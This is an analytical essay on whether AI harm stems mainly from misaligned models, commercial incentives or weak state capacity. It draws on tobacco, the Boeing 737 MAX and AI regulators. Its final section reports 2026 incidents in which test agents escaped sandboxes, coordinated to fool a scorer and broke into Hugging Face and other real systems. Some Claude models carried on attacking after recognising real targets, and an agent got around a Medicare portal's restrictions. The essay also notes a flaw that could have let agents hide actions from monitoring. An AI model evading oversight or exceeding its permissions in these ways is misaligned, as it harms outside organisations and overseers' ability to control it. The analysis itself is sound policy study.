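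Companies' efforts to protect these products are better evidence about incentives. By the early 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the big American cigarette companies responded by publishing a statement in hundreds of newspapers, questioning the findings and promising to support research. A 1969 memo from one of them, Brown & Williamson, included the line "Doubt is our product". The companies could delay regulation and reassure smokers just by keeping the question open, without proving that cigarettes were safe.

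Gilmore and colleagues describe similar conduct in other industries. They report that the drug company Merck hid the danger its painkiller Vioxx posed to the heart by misrepresenting the results of a trial. British American Tobacco paid as little as $3,000 to change legislation in Burundi, and 82 organisations with links to the tobacco industry opposed a single British policy, which made the opposition look much wider than it was.

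Unlike cigarette companies in 1954, AI developers have so far talked often about the dangers of their products. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Some critics think this talk also serves the industry. The comparison with tobacco fits better for specific faults in a model. The developer knows more than anyone else about how often its model misbehaves and whether a fix has worked, and it earns money while outsiders are unsure.

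### Promises and money at Anthropic

Anthropic is a good test of this view because its founders set out to be more careful than their competitors. For years its safety policy included a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The company dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, published that month.

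The new policy closely matches what the race model predicts for a team that knows its rivals' capabilities. The leader takes as much care as its lead allows and stops taking care when the lead disappears. A defender of the change could argue, perhaps correctly, that a lone pause achieves little if a less careful company takes the lead, but every company in the race can make the same argument.

The cost of a pause has also grown. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It had also signed agreements for $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel, as The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) notes. NDTV Profit's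 *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that customers mostly pay Anthropic according to how much they use its models, while many of its costs are fixed, so if it held back a product for several months, it would lose the income and still have to pay those costs.

Investors may have little direct influence. Public shareholders get no say in how Anthropic is run, and Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control through a special class of shares. The founders could in principle choose safety over profit without being voted out. But he reports that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Founders who believe this will feel pressure to hurry even if shareholders don't push them.

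The filing also illustrates the externality. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could cause safety incidents and "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The complaint is partly unfair, since a prospectus is meant for investors and Anthropic publishes separate risk reports. But American law requires a company to describe the dangers to its investors in great detail before selling them shares, and there is no equally demanding document for the people who might be harmed.

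Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists losing control of AI, misuse and economic disruption as the serious risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and writes that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make them more acute. He therefore treats competition as a risk factor rather than a danger in itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the incentives but thinks they matter more. He calls a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

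### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence against this view is that developers sometimes slow down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

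OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

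OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had said that a pilot review earlier in the year found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

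Anthropic then made a longer delay, moving the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027. No incident had forced the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than a hundred others, and would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

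*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, is skeptical of Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one, and it released new models in September and November as usual. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day. If investors thought caution would make Anthropic lose its position, the price should have fallen.

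These episodes disprove the claim that firms never give up anything for safety. They fit a more careful version of the view, in which firms slow down as long as they can keep their competitive position. Each pause lasted weeks, and the company that began it decided when to end it. The two OpenAI pauses also followed embarrassing failures, when carrying on could have driven away customers and provoked new laws. But if self-interest can explain both haste and caution, the theory risks fitting any evidence. Its proponents need to state in advance what would count against it, and a good candidate is a firm that keeps holding back a profitable model while a rival overtakes it.

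Amodei says Anthropic partly did this when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. OpenAI also made a sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though it was selling a replacement within two months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues more ambitiously that competition can also improve safety. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but says that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This challenges the race model's assumption that precautions only slow a team down, since they can also help a company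 hire. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that a company has to stay near the front for it to work well, so Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI at the same time. The practices that spread this way are likely to be those that job candidates can see and care about, which may not include the most important ones.

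### Ted Chiang's self-portrait of capitalism

Some people go further and say that the fear of misaligned AI is really a fear of companies. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made this argument in a 2017 BuzzFeed News essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found the story believable because their own companies already behaved like this, pursuing growth single-mindedly and ignoring the damage.

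Chiang argued that the strawberry-picking AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal still makes sense. He thought companies lacked it too, because capitalism does not reward them for it. In his view, Silicon Valley's leaders imagine superintelligence as capitalism without restraints, so the AI they fear resembles their own companies.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2018, in *Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, that a likeness between companies and AI does not make either of them harmless. This seems right, because where a fear came from tells us little about whether the danger is real.

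The likeness between companies and AI systems could even support the case for putting misaligned AI first if, as Carlsmith's comparison with corporations suggests, a capable AI system would be harder to correct than a company. Chiang's argument works better as a point about priorities. Companies already exist and are choosing the goals of the AI systems they build. A company that ignores the damage it does to strangers may well train a system to do the same, and then the two problems are difficult to tell apart.

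### Rivals, liability and market structure

If commercial incentives are the main source of danger, we would expect developers to take fewer precautions as their rivals get closer. We would also expect the amount of harm to depend more on who has to pay for it and how many firms are competing than on how engineers design the models.

The evidence on rivals is mixed. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise fits the prediction well. Its delay in November fits less well, since Amodei said its competitors were only months behind. Gray Swan's tests of reward hacking are also a difficulty for this view, because they found a gap between companies that market structure can't explain. OpenAI and Anthropic compete about as closely as any two companies, yet their models cheated much less often than those of Google DeepMind and xAI, which sell in the same market under much the same laws.

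A defender could reply that reward hacking annoys paying customers, so firms have a commercial reason to fix it. If so, firms should repair faults that hurt their customers sooner than faults that hurt other people. There is a little support for this. The Straits Times reports that after the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But a proper test would compare how quickly firms repair both kinds of fault, which the number of organisations informed doesn't show.

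People who hold this view also disagree about what kind of market would be safest. In the race model, fewer teams are safer, and the paper suggests mergers. Gilmore and colleagues see concentration as part of the problem, because a few very large corporations can more easily weaken the policies meant to restrain them. A merger between two AI developers might therefore reduce the pressure to hurry while making the new company harder to regulate. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how independent the government is.

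Liability is a more promising test, because a law can change who pays without changing the models. Amodei has asked for companies to remain liable for damage caused by carelessness even if they comply with AI regulations, according to Mynavi News. If such a rule made developers delay risky releases without any new alignment technique, this would be strong evidence that incentives had been the main problem. No developer has had to pay for an AI catastrophe, so nobody knows how much the prospect of liability would change their behaviour. Liability would probably change little if courts and officials could not find out what happened inside the company.

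## The case for putting weak state capacity first

People who put weak state capacity first think that most remedies for misaligned AI and commercial incentives depend on government. Liability and a company's promise to pause, for example, both work better if somebody outside the company can check what it is doing. The argument is that every society has reckless firms and faulty machines, so the amount of damage depends on whether a public body can see a danger, judge it and stop it.

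Julie Guirado, who directs the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, makes a version of this argument in Persuasion (2026). She points out that cars, aircraft, medicines and nuclear power all operate under systems of public accountability, which took time to build and did not end innovation. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes how American government researchers crash cars with dummies inside into walls, publish the results and set national standards. Nothing similar happened when Anthropic discovered that its Mythos model could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Guirado, no regulator had advance notice, and the company alone decided who could use the model.

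### From a fault to a recall

To stop a dangerous product, a government needs information about the fault, experts who can judge that information, legal power to act on their judgement, and the means to enforce its decision. In the story of the repair agent, the inspectors lacked the information. They might have understood the danger of a muted alarm, but they never heard about one.

A failure at any other step does similar damage. If an office receives thousands of pages of test results but employs nobody who can interpret them, it will tend to accept the firm's own summary. Experts without legal power can only ask the firm to make changes. A firm can also ignore a legal order if it expects no inspection, or if the fine is smaller than the profit from disobeying.

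Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. The government then stops 41% of dangerous products. If the third step, legal power, succeeds only 10% of the time, the share falls to 5%, and hiring experts who never make a mistake would raise it only to 6%. Money spent on a step that already works fairly well achieves little while another step nearly always fails. In practice, the steps also affect one another. For example, the power to demand documents brings in information, and experts know which documents to demand.

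### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented recent failure of this kind involved the Boeing 737 MAX, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, certified on 8 March 2017. The plane's larger engines made it unstable in some conditions, so Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

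This happened on 29 October 2018 on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people.

The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It explains that the FAA let some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, check designs against its rules on its behalf. Four of these representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had found the result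 "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives had told the FAA about the test pilot's result.

In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the plane at low speed. Within hours, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA officials who gave permission learned about the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

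The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify a plane, and it grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, though China, the European Union (EU) and Canada had acted first. This power did little good earlier because the important information had stayed inside Boeing. The FAA's offices also communicated badly with one another, and the committee concluded that the agency had eroded its ability to oversee Boeing by delegating too much. These are failures of state capacity, since an agency with more people examining the plane directly would have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

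Other findings describe regulatory capture, which the committee blamed for the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". Several FAA officials documented cases in which managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. One concerned lightning protection on a different plane, the 787. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 49% of the FAA employees who responded believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason people did not report them. Hiring more engineers would not have solved this, because managers were overruling the engineers they already had.

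Delegation is harder to classify, because a regulator that cannot examine every component has to rely on the manufacturer's engineers, whose pay and promotion depend on the manufacturer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure". A regulator that relies on these engineers for long enough may lose the knowledge it needs to notice what they leave out, so weak capacity can lead to regulatory capture even without bribery.

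Someone who puts commercial incentives first could reasonably blame Boeing instead. The company was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and the programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room and cut 2,000 hours from testing of the plane's electronics. But the two manufacturers had competed for decades, and the committee called the crashes extraordinary because aviation had become so much safer over the previous twenty years. A defender of the state capacity view can argue that commercial pressure was always present and that public checks usually kept it from killing people. The long safe period is better evidence for this view than the crashes are, although better engineering also contributed to that safety.

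### Testing without legal power

The United States has no AI regulator comparable to the Federal Aviation Administration. As of March 2026, it had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The closest thing to a regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using "super intelligence" because it is the president's preferred term for AI.

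Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government loan brings this year's total to about $15 million, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times that funding and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at an eighth of the British one. Both comparisons suggest the institute has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

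These sums are tiny beside what developers spend. Anthropic's long-term computing agreements alone average about $130 million a day, so CAISI's $10 million would cover less than two hours of them. A regulator does not need to match this spending, because inspecting a model costs far less than building one, but it does need to hire from the same small group of experts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that such people can easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI has still attracted some of them, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models.

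Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to make CAISI permanent, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million, which Transformer reports is the most that House rules currently allow.

CAISI's problems go beyond money. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. It had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor left after three months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and in November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could now soften findings to please the industry,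 while others hope that closer ties will bring CAISI more money and attention.

Neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute can compel developers to do anything, but the British institute seems to have more influence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. An institute with information and expertise can therefore achieve something without legal power, at least when developers cooperate.

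The White House accord of September 2026 also depends on companies' cooperation. Signatories agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to prevent their systems from hacking others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press notes that the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Developers can also limit what outside evaluators see or stop working with them. The arrangement resembles the FAA's reliance on Boeing's representatives, but it lacks an enforcement power like the FAA's authority to ground planes.

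American states have tried to fill the gap. Guirado counts 73 AI laws that 27 states passed in 2025, on subjects ranging from children's safety online to human involvement in medical decisions. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state laws he considered excessive. The number of laws is also a poor measure of capacity, because each state needs people who can examine the systems its laws cover.

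### Enforcement in the European Union

The EU has much stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models and order changes (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

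The largest possible fine would be small for a company like Anthropic. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 only equalled that of the first half, its turnover for the year would be about $33 billion and the maximum fine about $1 billion, which is less than 1% of its cash. A fine of that size might stop a developer from hiding documents, but it is small compared with the damage a catastrophe would cause. The risk of losing European customers would probably deter developers more.

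The AI Office is also short of people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit responsible for the new powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* similarly reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The office has also struggled to recruit. When Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* appeared, the office had more than 125 staff and hoped to hire 35 more by the end of that year, but it was still looking for a head of its safety unit.

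The office nevertheless started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information in late August, as described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are inadequate, the office can examine its model directly.

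Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The agents had escaped from tests, and some legal experts think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. Even if courts accept this reading, the office could enforce the rules only after a model under test had escaped and affected that market.

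### Where inspection should make a difference

If weak state capacity is the main source of danger, the same model from the same firm should do less harm where inspection is strong. This is hard to test because developers usually release a model in many countries at once, so the quality of one country's inspection affects people elsewhere. Similarly, the FAA certified the 737 MAX in the United States, but both crashes happened abroad, and only eight of the 157 people who died on the Ethiopian flight were American. The British institute's work in finding vulnerabilities presumably helped American users as well.

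The view also predicts that laws will change little without staff to enforce them. The EU's requirement to publish training-data summaries provides some support. Before the office used its new powers, more than 30 companies had neither published summaries nor joined its informal talks about compliance. If most now comply, enforcement will probably be the reason, because the requirement has not changed.

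A newer EU ban, in force since 2 December 2026, could provide a better test. It covers AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities will enforce the ban together with the AI Office. These authorities will apply the same law with different levels of staff and skill. If the banned apps end up equally easy or equally hard to find in every member country, capacity matters less than this view suggests.

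Gray Swan's reward-hacking tests count against putting weak state capacity first. They found a wide gap between the models of American developers who all work under the same federal government, so government capacity cannot explain that gap any better than market structure could.

A better-funded regulator would also face limits. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, even when they only book a flight. A test that checks whether the flight was booked can miss a serious mistake along the way. If developers cannot tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, government inspectors using the same methods cannot either. Someone who puts misaligned AI first would say that the second step, expertise, depends on alignment research that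 nobody has completed. A well-funded institute could do some of that research but might not succeed.

### Unable or unwilling

Many critics think governments could control AI developers if they wanted to. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the EU's AI law was still a draft, argues that most states worry more about regulating AI too much than too little, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. As a result, those with the most leverage over the technology are least interested in using it.

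The United States fits this description well. The administration chose to stop CAISI from publishing its assessments. The government also showed in 2026 that it could act against a developer, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and the company took them offline. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, but Transformer reports that its results had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government had the legal power to act and could enforce its decision, but the officials with the most technical knowledge did not make it.

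Europe fits it less well. The EU passed a demanding law and set large fines, which suggests it was willing, but it still has only about 40 people working on AI safety. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to Lawfare, the original proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards and arrangements for checking compliance were ready. Their unreadiness seems to have been a real obstacle here, although a reluctant government could use such a problem as an excuse.

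Willingness can also change much faster than capacity. A parliament may act within a week of a disaster, while recruiting and training inspectors takes years. Just Security describes a related problem identified by the scholar David Collingridge. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify doing so, and by the time the harm is obvious, control has become slow and expensive. A public body that tests models early can find evidence of harm sooner, which may make politicians more willing to act.

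Companies influence that willingness too. Guirado says AI companies have funded political groups that support friendly candidates and try to block state laws. Just Security suggests that large companies ask for regulation partly in the hope that friendly rules will raise their competitors' costs. The growth of private research also makes governments more dependent on companies for advice. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. About 70% of people with new AI doctorates now go into industry, compared with 20% two decades ago. A government that has to borrow experts from the companies it regulates is in much the same position as the FAA was with Boeing.

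### States that race and states that spy

Governments may also be part of the danger. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to keep the United States ahead in AI, and its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. A more capable government might just develop AI faster to stay ahead of rivals. Governments that strictly regulated civilian nuclear reactors also competed to build enough nuclear weapons to destroy one another.

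Building AI and inspecting it require different abilities, and a government can pay for one while neglecting the other. Inspection would also help rival governments slow down together, because a government that cannot see what its own developers are training cannot credibly assure a rival that they have stopped. But this helps only if both governments want an agreement, so state capacity cannot remove race dynamics by itself.

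The remaining worry is that a stronger state would misuse what it controls. Officials who can demand access to the most capable models might use them for surveillance or propaganda, and a well-aligned model would obey. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration is treating model safety as a matter of national security that requires secrecy, and that this overshadows risks to privacy and civil rights. China shows how much control a capable state can have over companies. According to Just Security, it is the only country to have successfully broken up large technology companies, in a campaign from 2020 to 2023 that reduced their share value by trillions of dollars. Few people who want stricter regulation would want their government to have all the powers that made this campaign possible.

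This objection seems right about concentrated power, but it does not apply equally to all four steps. An inspectorate that can see developers' test results, employ good experts and publish their findings would give a government little help in spying on its citizens. The power to seize or redirect a model is much more dangerous, and a country could require a court's approval before anyone uses that power. The FAA's experience suggests also protecting technical staff whose managers dislike their conclusions. That would make it harder for companies to capture an inspectorate or for politicians to silence it.

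## Whether the causes can be separated: the AI incidents of 2026

The three views differ on what would have prevented harm: a better-behaved model, a more careful firm, or a public body with the power to step in. Four incidents in 2026 allow a rough check of these views. In each, AI agents under test acted against outsiders' computer systems without permission. The organisations that ran the models published detailed accounts of three incidents, and the Australian government described the fourth. None came close to a catastrophe, so they are better evidence about how the causes combine than about how bad the result could be.

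### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program by a prescribed route, working alone in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents instead found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on dozens of servers and, according to OpenAI's longer technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

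*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to agents looking up solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues thought the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, since they had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

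OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led responders to ExploitGym agents doing the same, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software store. After repairing the store, OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

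Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff connected the two events and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July. It then locked away the research model, paused some training, and began requiring monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

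The models' conduct was clearly part of the cause. Their instructions told them to use the prescribed route, and many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was not allowed. One reasoned that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

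The test also made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI's training had produced agents that rarely gave up, and the test gave many of them impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken by the prescribed route. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

OpenAI's carelessness mattered too. It had software that reads a model's reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since tuned its monitoring with knowledge of the incident and staff had already received one alert in June without stopping the run. OpenAI also found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure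 when run with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses.

It is harder to show that commercial pressure caused the carelessness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for a safety purpose, to measure what the models could do at their most dangerous. The restart on 7 July looks hasty, but haste can come from a research schedule or overconfidence as well as from competition.

No American inspector had the power to halt the tests. An inspector who saw the June alert might have halted them, but OpenAI's own responders, who knew the system better than an outsider would, saw it and decided not to. Wijk and colleagues investigated only afterwards, for six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates and had to agree to the questions, which excluded its safeguards and its response. It could also redact non-public information. A commenter on the LessWrong version of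 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called these terms "extremely restrictive" and suggested that the law should force companies to accept investigators after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a milder proposal from METR, that companies log all such incidents and ideally let independent researchers investigate the worst.

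Many security specialists blame poor practice. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the warnings that OpenAI missed. A practitioner quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* thinks the speed of the attack should worry defenders but calls the rogue-AI narrative "definitely overblown". A Hugging Face staff member told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

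Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), however, reports that researchers think security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra, in Defense One (2026), called this incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases. Weak security explains how the agents got out and their training explains why they tried, so the two explanations are compatible. People who emphasize one or the other disagree about which problem will be easier to fix, and the incident does not show who is right.

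### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and identified the three cases on 24 July. It contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

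The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of text on a simulated network. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left them connected. They therefore came across real systems while believing that everything around them was part of an exercise. Anthropic calls this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software through which a model receives its task and acts.)

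That description fits how the incidents began better than how they continued. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs, reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, but that never led it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

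Opus 4.7's conduct counts as misaligned, even though Anthropic's mistake created the opportunity, because nobody at the company intended its models to continue after recognising a real victim. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 also fell short and plans more training. The newest of the three models behaved best, though Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic and Irregular missed ordinary precautions. They could have checked every path to the internet before starting, watched the logs as the tests ran, and read more of the transcripts afterwards. These steps are much easier than aligning a model, which is the best argument for attributing the incidents to poor security. The incidents also went unnoticed for up to three months, and Anthropic looked for them only after a rival had reported its own.

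Irregular, an outside organisation, also missed the open connection, but it was a partner in the tests, closer to a supplier than an inspector. Whether a public inspector would have done better depends on whether anyone would have thought to ask about the connection. That seems more likely now than it was in April.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is harder to blame on instructions to hack than the previous two incidents, because OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), on 18 June the agent got around restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal blocked some of its requests. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

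The damage seems to have been small. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes the non-public material as aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. Three other public bodies may also have been affected. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the breach may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

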